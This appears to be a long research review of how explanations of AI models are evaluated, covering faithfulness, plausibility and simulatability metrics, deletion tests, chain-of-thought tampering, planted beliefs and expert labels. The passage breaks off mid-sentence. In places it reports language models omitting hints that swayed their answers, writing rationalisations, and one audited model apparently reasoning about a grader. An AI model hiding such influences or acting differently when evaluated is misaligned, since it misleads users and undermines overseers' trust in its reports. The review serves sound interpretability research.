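# Proxy measures of explanation quality: faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability, and whether they track usefulness

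## What are explanations of a model for, and how is their quality judged?

An explanation of an AI model is any output meant to show a person or a program why the model behaved as it did. It may be a heat map over a photograph, a written reason, or a description of what happens inside the model. Explanations are needed because inspecting a neural network directly reveals little. The network turns its input into an answer by arithmetic on millions or billions of learned, unlabeled numbers called weights. Researchers call the field explainable AI or interpretability, and mostly use the two names interchangeably.

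People want explanations to help with a task, such as deciding whether to accept an answer or finding out why a model fails. The usefulness of an explanation is how much it improves performance on that task. Researchers seldom measure usefulness and more often grade explanations by a proxy, a property that is cheaper or easier to measure. The common proxies are faithfulness (whether the explanation matches how the model reached its output), plausibility (whether people find it convincing) and simulatability (whether it helps an observer predict the model). *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes such properties as only weakly tied to the purposes that explanations serve in practice.

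### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, a score for its importance to the output. The heat map is its usual form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a well-known method of this kind, LIME. To explain one image, LIME divides it into patches, greys out random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting an altered copy for more the closer it is to the original. The coefficients of the linear model become the scores of the patches. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises

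L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the model under study, π measures closeness to the original image, L is the error that *g* makes in reproducing *f* on nearby images, and Ω grows with the complexity of *g*. The first term asks for accuracy about the model and the second for something short enough to read. The two usually pull against each other.

A self-explanation is a reason that a language model gives in words for its own output. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers first introduced chains of thought to get better answers, and later came to use them as explanations too. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant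 had earned $5,000 more.

Other methods describe the inside of the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a few active features, which people then try to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that produces prose directly. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score.

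### What people want explanations for

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system doesn't need explaining if its mistakes have minor consequences or long experience has shown that it works. They give the example of software that sorts letters by postal code without human intervention. They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem leaves out something people care about, which they call incompleteness. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write down as a test. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the tests left out.

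What users of an explanation need to notice depends on who they are. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, distinguishes between developers who inspect the data or the model's structure, experts who ask whether a prediction fits what their profession knows, and affected people who ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. Four purposes of explanations recur in the literature.

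One use of an explanation is to help someone decide whether to rely on a model's answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician who must decide whether to order a biopsy, given a chest radiograph, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish this decision from whether to trust the model as a whole, a question that comes up before anyone deploys it. A physician may have good reason to reject one answer from a reliable model.

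Explanations are also used to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. The heat maps showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages from outside the newsgroups, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

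Auditing means searching a model for faults, often before its release, without knowing in advance what to look for. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that researchers auditing Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 read descriptions of its activations and found cases where it appeared to reason about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading.

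The last purpose is to help people contest decisions made about them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They contrast it with recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and with justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. In the loan example, "Earn $5,000 more" is decent advice, but it gives the applicant no hint that the bank had the wrong income on file. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and so a weak basis for contesting decisions that rest on such errors.

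European law already requires explanations for this purpose. The EU Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems have a related right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). However, the date for complying with the obligations on such systems has moved to December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

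### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written reasons and attached to a classifier will probably produce explanations that read well, but nothing guarantees that they have any connection with what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge has no reason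 to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation shorter than the model must leave something out, so it will differ from the model on some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They ask instead for ways to tell when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful". That is a sensible request, but it makes the required degree of faithfulness depend on what the explanation is for.

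Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs. It goes back to two tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, correct or not. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

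The boundary between simulatability and faithfulness is not settled. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing tests of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar test for language models, in which a second model reads a self-explanation and predicts how the first will answer a related question. The gain in accuracy counts as the explanation's faithfulness. There is still a case for keeping the terms apart, because an observer can predict a model correctly from an explanation that is wrong about how the model works, as long as it mentions something correlated with the real cause.

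### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to actual use. Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to experts doing the real task or a shortened version of it. If the explanation is for doctors, the outcome to measure is their diagnoses, and a proper baseline is how much a human colleague's explanation would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a task simple enough for lay people. It includes the simulation tests, as well as studies that show people two explanations and ask which is better. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal quantity as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, or how much the model's output changes when a program deletes the words that a heat map marks as important.

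Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluating explanations with proxies, without human subjects, mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. The first open problem on their list is which proxies suit which real applications. To answer it, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell. They recognized that filling it in would be slow, because every cell requires a study in a real application.

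The most obvious reason to use proxies is that studies with people take time, money and ethical approval, and doctors or pilots are hard to recruit. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, both used terms for human testing in the title or abstract and contained a human study. This surely underestimates how many papers test on people, because the search misses studies that the abstract leaves out. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, found that about 20% had a user study and 33% had only anecdotal evidence. Even if 20% is right, most methods are not tested on people. User studies also don't always test usefulness. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers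 asked people little more than whether they thought the explanation was explainable, which is a question about plausibility.

The other reason concerns faithfulness in particular. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that to check an explanation against a network's true reasoning, somebody must already know that reasoning, in which case nobody would need the explanation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people judge plausibility. Anthropic gives the same reason for its reconstruction score, since researchers do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check a description of it directly. Sometimes researchers can check an explanation directly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small models that used at most ten features for any input, so they could see which features the models used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Researchers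 cannot do this for large networks unless they plant the behaviour themselves.

### A husky taken for a wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 misleading photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

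They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's heat maps for the same photographs, three students still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

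The experiment deserves its fame, partly because it measures something close to a purpose of explanations, which is to help people decide whether to trust a model. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group took a second look without heat maps. The only classifier they saw was also a bad one, so more suspicion was always the right response. The result therefore cannot show that heat maps help people tell a bad classifier from a good one.

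Because we know the fault, we can grade different explanations of the same mistake. Suppose the owner of the misclassified husky, or the engineer responsible, receives one of the four explanations below.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Can a person predict the classifier from it? | Purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map on the snow | Largely | Depends on the test | Partly, after several maps | Finding the fault; doubting answers on snowy photographs |
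| Heat map on the snout | No | Yes | No, it misleads | None; it invites misplaced trust |
| Full list of the weights | Completely | No, nobody can take it in | No, though a program can | Exact checks by software |
| "It says wolf when there is snow" | Yes about behaviour, silent about mechanism | Yes | Yes, for most photographs | Finding the fault; deciding on release; contesting the answer |

The plausibility of the snow map depends on how it is measured. Someone who wonders why the classifier got this husky wrong will find the map convincing. But researchers often measure plausibility by agreement with parts of the input that human annotators have marked, as Sun notes. An annotator asked what makes an animal a wolf would mark the snout and ears, so the snout map would score highest and the snow map, which exposes the fault, would score lowest.

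The list of weights has the opposite problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful, but say that no user can be expected to follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it. The Court of Justice similarly held that merely communicating an algorithm "does not constitute a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation".

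The one-line rule does best, but it is only roughly right. The classifier might also label a husky on pale sand as a wolf, because a light background at the bottom of the photograph was enough. A rule can also predict the classifier's output well without naming its cause. "It labels photographs taken in winter as wolves" would predict quite well too, but an engineer who believed it might balance the training photographs by season and leave the link between snow and wolves in place.

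### Two ways a proxy can fail

A proxy can fail because the metric does not measure the property it is named after. A common test of faithfulness hides the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) warns that if a program hides the snow in the husky picture by replacing each patch with its average colour, the result is an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. A classifier that detects snow might still answer "wolf", and a correct explanation would then score poorly on the test. *LIMEtree* doubts LIME's heat map of the husky for the same reason, since LIME also works by hiding patches. This does not cast doubt on the classifier's reliance on snow, for which the choice of training photographs and the 60 further answers provide separate evidence.

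A proxy can also fail because the property, however well measured, does not serve the explanation's purpose. The list of weights is perfectly faithful but does not help the dog's owner. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users will learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and will make better decisions, although every heat map misstates what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg use the case to show that good user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. It also shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful for deciding which answers to accept, though the same heat maps would not help an engineer repair the model.

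A better metric can fix the first of these failures but not the second. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for tests of traits they cannot observe, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on testing language models, explains their terms. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, and one aspect of it, ecological validity, is whether the test is relevant to real settings. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) likewise separates whether a safety evaluation captures its target property from whether that property has any connection to the harms that motivated the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that anyone introducing a new metric state how a method could score well on it without improving the property in question.

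Sometimes it is hard to tell which failure has occurred. Bazzani and Mossing tracked natural language autoencoders over twelve training runs. All their evaluations improved in the first 100 rounds. After that the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became a worse guide to some of the things an auditor might want, such as the historical period of a book excerpt, which the model represents internally but reports poorly when asked. Perhaps the period contributes little to rebuilding an activation, so training replaced it with details that contribute more. In that case, better reconstruction no longer serves the auditor's purpose. But Bazzani and Mossing also note that a description can satisfy the training objective by repeating the surrounding text word for word, which reveals almost nothing about the model's processing. To the extent that this happens, the score does not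 measure the quality of a description.

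## Do faithfulness metrics measure faithfulness?

Nobody has a record of a neural network's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so most faithfulness metrics rely on an experiment. A researcher changes the input, the explanation or the model, and predicts how the output should respond if the explanation is faithful. The explanation scores well if the prediction is correct. This prediction can be unreliable because the output can change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

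### Deleting the important words

Deletion is the simplest such experiment. If a heat map marks the words that a classifier relied on, then removing those words should make the classifier less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the marked words, and *m* the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text. Then

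comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words takes away what the model relied on. Despite the name, its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because the highlighted words are enough on their own. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the explanation does well on both.

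A heat map gives every word a score, so someone must also decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. Because this average means little by itself, they compare it with the average for a heat map of random scores. For one classifier of film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and random scores had 0.058. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much it draws on each word, had 0.129. But attention agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, so deletion scores at least don't just measure plausibility.

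It is less clear whether these metrics measure faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure it an open question. Some of their results are hard to interpret. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the model was on average more confident when it was given only the words LIME had marked than when it was given the whole passage. LIME may have found the decisive evidence and the rest may have been a distraction, or the model may behave erratically when it is given a handful of disconnected words.

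### Unfamiliar inputs

Machine learning models are only reliable on inputs that resemble their training data, and photographs with most of their pixels missing don't resemble the ones a model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images with the same damage, and these were 63.53% accurate. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike the ones it was trained on.

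Their remedy, remove and retrain, is to replace the pixels each explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, train new classifiers on the result, and measure how far accuracy falls. They checked the procedure on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried any information, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so a completely wrong explanation looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all the useless features, 75% of the total, were gone. On real photographs, three widely used methods did no better than a random ranking. Only two techniques clearly beat it, both of which combine many noisy heat maps into one.

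Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it means testing a different classifier from the one explained. For example, the classifier that took a husky for a wolf relied on the snow. If someone blanked out the snow in every training photograph, a new classifier could learn to use snouts and ears instead. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and the correct explanation of the old classifier would then get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for features that carry the same information, where accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. They suggest removing pixels in stages and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy.

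Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished heat maps without using the model or the data. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that such alterations cannot add information about the model. Yet they often improved the maps' scores. Song and colleagues traced the effect to a bias in favour of blurry maps, so a method can rise in the ranking without revealing more about the model.

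The filler that replaces the deleted pixels can also favour one method over another. Hooker and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which measures each pixel's contribution relative to a reference image, in their case a black one. It multiplies the result by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so a black pixel always scores zero. That score looks right if the deletion test also uses black filler, because removing the pixel then changes nothing. With grey filler, removing the same pixel may change the output, which would make the zero look wrong. LIME may have a similar advantage because it also works by hiding parts of the input, which could partly explain why it did so well in *ERASER*.

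These tests date from when the typical model was a classifier and the typical explanation was a heat map. Researchers now mostly want to know whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, and they have developed other metrics for that. The newer metrics also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

### Tampering with a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's chain of thought and checked whether its answer changed. In one example, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. Asked what percentage of the whole population owns at least four, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2% from a list of options. The researchers then had another language model introduce a mistake into the reasoning by changing 24% to 20%. Continuing from the altered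 text, the first model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead. Because changing the reasoning changed the answer, the model was probably using the reasoning.

The table lists this test and the other common metrics for written explanations.

| Metric | What the researcher does | Sign of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain of thought short and asks for an answer | The answer changes |
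| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain of thought with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word into the question that changes the answer | The explanation mentions the word |
| Hints | Adds a hint to the question that changes the answer | The explanation mentions the hint |
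| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of one step | The answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation | The influences match |

CC-SHAP differs most from the rest. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) compute a Shapley value for each input word, which is its average effect on the output across many combinations of the other words. They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation, then score the similarity of the two sets of values from −1 to 1. They present the score as a measure of whether a model is consistent with itself, which is a more modest claim than measuring faithfulness.

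Lanham and colleagues also made modest claims. They designed each test to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful. Early answering and adding mistakes check whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Paraphrasing checks whether the choice of words carries hidden information. Filler tokens, which were strings of dots, check whether a model does better simply because it has more time to compute, and they didn't improve accuracy. The researchers also warned that reasoning can be faithful even when the answer was fixed beforehand, and that reasoning which affects the answer can still be unfaithful. Later researchers turned the tests into scores of faithfulness and mostly left out this warning.

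On easy school science questions, the model was 96% accurate with or without a chain of thought, and writing one changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On seven of the eight tasks, a smaller model depended more on its written reasoning than the largest one did. The obvious interpretation is that a model doesn't need written reasoning for problems it can solve without it. Whether the answer changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the text describes how the model solves the problem. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct derivation, but would give the same answer without it.

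### Models with planted beliefs

To test a metric properly, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, obtained them by changing what a model believes. They gave one version of a model the belief that Rihanna is a researcher, and another version the belief that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. A metric passes if it gives the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. Its overall result, which they call diagnosticity, is

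*D* = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics, including simulatability, on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. A metric that assigned graded scores at random would get about 0.50. No metric did significantly better than that on every task with both models, and on the reasoning task none did with either model.

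Much of the failure of the pass/fail metrics comes from coarse scoring. Counterfactual edits scored 0.000 on every task, but the metric didn't rate the wrong explanation higher each time. It can only pass or fail an explanation, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Under that rule, even flipping a coin for each explanation would score only 0.25. On the fact-checking task, the pass/fail version of the filler-token metric scored 0.008, while the graded version scored 0.824.

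That explanation doesn't apply to the graded metrics. The filler-token metric scored 0.824 with Qwen but only 0.280 with Gemma, which means that with Gemma it usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. Early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.416. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric and was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons, but its best score was only 0.609. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting an explanation short can leave a nonsensical fragment, so the model reacts to the odd text and not to the missing reasoning. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem with damaged photographs.

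A failure to plant the beliefs could also explain these results, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations. A model that has taken on a belief should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation. The models nearly always did so on the fact-checking task, so the contrast between Qwen and Gemma there is good evidence against the metrics. On the analogies they did so less than half the time, probably because the planted beliefs concerned well-known capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores on that task, 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen, should therefore be given little weight.

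The test is also quite artificial. In the main experiments, the researchers planted a belief by placing a statement in the model's context, and they supplied the explanations themselves. But this should make the test easy, because the two explanations differ plainly and one of them agrees with the planted statement. A metric that cannot tell them apart is unlikely to do better on a long chain of thought with subtle faults. In tests of four of the metrics on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, using larger models did not consistently improve the results.

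### Comparing metrics with human labels

Human judgement is another standard for faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts could not see the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or selective use of evidence. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, but they could have agreed because they looked for the same signs, even if those signs did not reveal what the models did.

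Shen and colleagues used these labels to compare eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a method finds more of the unfaithful chains and falls when it flags faithful ones. Adding mistakes did well on algebra problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 66.7 against 37.4 for random guessing. Paraphrasing scored only 21.3 on the same kind of problem with Qwen 2.5 7B, where guessing scored 40.7. Asking another language model to judge the reasoning worked best overall. That success is hard to assess, because the judge is given the same text as the experts and may respond to the same signs. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people asked to judge faithfulness judge plausibility instead, and their objection applies to both the labels and the model judge.

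Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the labels to examine a metric that removes one step of the reasoning at a time. For a chain of *T* steps leading to answer *a*, the score is

(1/*T*) Σ | *P*(*a* given all steps) − *P*(*a* given all steps except step *i*) |

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the sum runs over every step *i*. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which supposedly makes the chain faithful.

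They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A perfect metric has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. The step-removal metric scored 0.349 on 633 chains (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389). In about two thirds of pairs, it gave the higher score to the chain that experts had called unfaithful.

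Angdembay and colleagues propose that the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the answer's probability hardly changes and the reasoning gets a low faithfulness score. A model that is justifying an answer it could not otherwise reach has only the text to rely on, so removing a step changes the probability more and the score is higher. The averages fit this account. Among chains that ended in correct answers, those labeled faithful scored 0.230 and those labeled as rationalisations scored 0.405. The AUROC was 0.333 for these chains and 0.470 for chains that ended in wrong answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

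The account also fits the older result that a model depends least on its written reasoning when the questions are easy. The labels are open to doubt, though. In the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the chains labeled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Predicting the labels from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the metrics they derived from the reasoning. They acknowledge that the experts plausibly knew which answers were right, in which case the labels may partly record correctness. In an earlier version of the labels, the share was about 52%, which suggests that the labels are also not very stable.

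To get around this, Angdembay and colleagues built a second test without annotators. They collected problems that a model had got wrong, asked again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with problems that the model had solved unaided. The step-removal metric again tended to score the hinted chains as more faithful, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, if the coupling account is right, the metric was bound to give the unaided chains low scores, because a model should be able to do without its written steps on problems it can solve unaided. The researchers acknowledge this, and treat the result more as support for their account than as independent evidence that the metric fails.

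Faithfulness requires a text to describe the model's process accurately, and the answer's dependence on the text does not guarantee that. A model could depend on every word of a justification that conceals the hint it started from. Dependence does show that the text is part of how the model reached the answer, however it looks to a reader, and a fluent solution to an easy problem might have played no part. The study leaves open whether the labels are right, but it shows that a high step-removal score is not evidence of what experts recognise as faithful reasoning.

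### Different facets of faithfulness

Metrics also disagree about the same text. In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models questions with hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied two other metrics to these chains, which the hint test had counted as unfaithful. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains that the unlearning metric could assess were faithful by that metric, and as many as 60% were faithful by the filler-token metric in one setting. Gemma 3 4B did comparatively well on filler tokens and poorly on unlearning, while the Llama models showed the reverse.

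They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation is spread across millions of operations, and no short text can report all of it. A chain of thought may therefore leave out the hint and still describe correctly what it does describe. To test this, they drew many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* samples mention it, the chance is

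1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C counts the ways of choosing *k* samples. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, the figure approached 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or in black squares beside the suggested option, extra samples barely helped.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful is sound, but this experiment only partly supports it. A user normally reads one chain of thought, not 16, and a mention in the ninth does not make the first more informative. By the researchers' own reasoning, the continued failure to mention the metadata and the black squares looks unfaithful rather than merely incomplete. Their conclusion that the metrics measure different things is better supported. The filler-token metric shows whether the answer depends on the text, and the hint metric shows whether the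 text mentions one particular cause, so a chain of thought can pass either test and fail the other.

If the metrics nevertheless measure something in common, training a model to score better on one should raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models with four to eight billion parameters. They generated several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model to prefer those with high scores. They then evaluated the trained model on the other metrics.

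Among the four metrics that alter the text, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. About 36 improvements would be expected in each set if training on one metric had no systematic effect on the others. The metrics evidently have something in common, but not much, since the average gain in the other metrics was below 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, whichever metric the researchers trained on. Training on the unlearning metric improved the text-based metrics more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

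Some of the metrics conflict. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes worsened its paraphrasing score in eight of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues note that a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the text changes, but scores well on the other three metrics by changing its answer. A model that ignored its chain of thought would score perfectly on paraphrasing and fail the other three, while one that reacted to any change would do the opposite. Ideally a model would ignore changes in wording and respond to changes in meaning, but none of these scores alone can show that it does.

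The researchers also combined the weight changes from separate training runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging the runs that targeted early answering and filler tokens raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler-token score from 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrasing score, which should be as close to zero as possible, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. Perhaps the merged model had become more sensitive to all changes in its reasoning, including harmless ones.

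Sun and colleagues also looked at how the chains of thought changed. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, but wrote that it might not help much. After training, it wrote that a spa trip means rest, which is good for health. Most of the gains shared by the text-based metrics came from better agreement between reasoning and answer. This agreement makes the text more coherent but doesn't show that it is faithful, because a good rationalisation would also agree with its answer.

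Developers may soon have more reason to care about the difference, because faithfulness metrics can also be used to train models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah and Y., 2026) used them as rewards for reinforcement learning, giving a model a higher reward for disclosing what influenced its answer. Even a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed some transfer between tests. After training only on random words inserted into the input, it also improved somewhat at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion. But transfer was weaker between types of influence than within a type. Such training reinforces whatever the metric rewards, so flaws in the metric carry over into the model's explanations.

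Sun and colleagues conclude that the text-based metrics capture separate facets of faithfulness and that researchers should report several of them. This is a reasonable response to the finding that metrics disagree, since metrics that measure different things can disagree and still be valid. But if this is right, no single score can be called the faithfulness of an explanation, and an improvement on one metric may not indicate an improvement on the others. Sun and colleagues also assume that each metric captures some facet of faithfulness, though they acknowledge that they measured how far the metrics agree and did not verify that any of them is valid.

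The idea that metrics measure different facets of faithfulness also does not explain their failures on models with planted beliefs, where one explanation matched the model's belief and the other did not. A metric that often scores the wrong explanation higher in these tests may still measure something real, such as how much an answer depends on the text before it. Determining whether that is a facet of faithfulness requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

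## Does a more faithful explanation help the person who uses it?

Even with a perfect measure of faithfulness, researchers would still need to test whether people do better with explanations that score higher on it. One can argue that faithfulness is neither sufficient nor necessary for usefulness. A faithful explanation can fail to help because nobody can understand it, like the full list of a network's weights, or because it answers a question the user did not have. A rough or even false explanation can improve a decision, for example by making someone recheck a doubtful answer.

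Each half of the argument needs only one good example to prove it, but we can't tell from examples how often such cases arise. A hospital choosing between two explanation methods wants to know whether the more faithful one will usually help its doctors more. Several experiments offer evidence on this, though some measure only how well people predict a model's outputs.

### Learning to predict a classifier

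Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people learn how an image classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed their screening for the three main experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images. One group saw only images and answers. Six groups also saw heat maps, with a different method for each group. An eighth group saw maps made without reference to the classifier, which marked whatever tends to catch the eye.

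Nobody saw a heat map during the tests. Otherwise, a map that gave away the classifier's answer would have earned a perfect score without teaching anyone how the classifier works. The researchers then calculated

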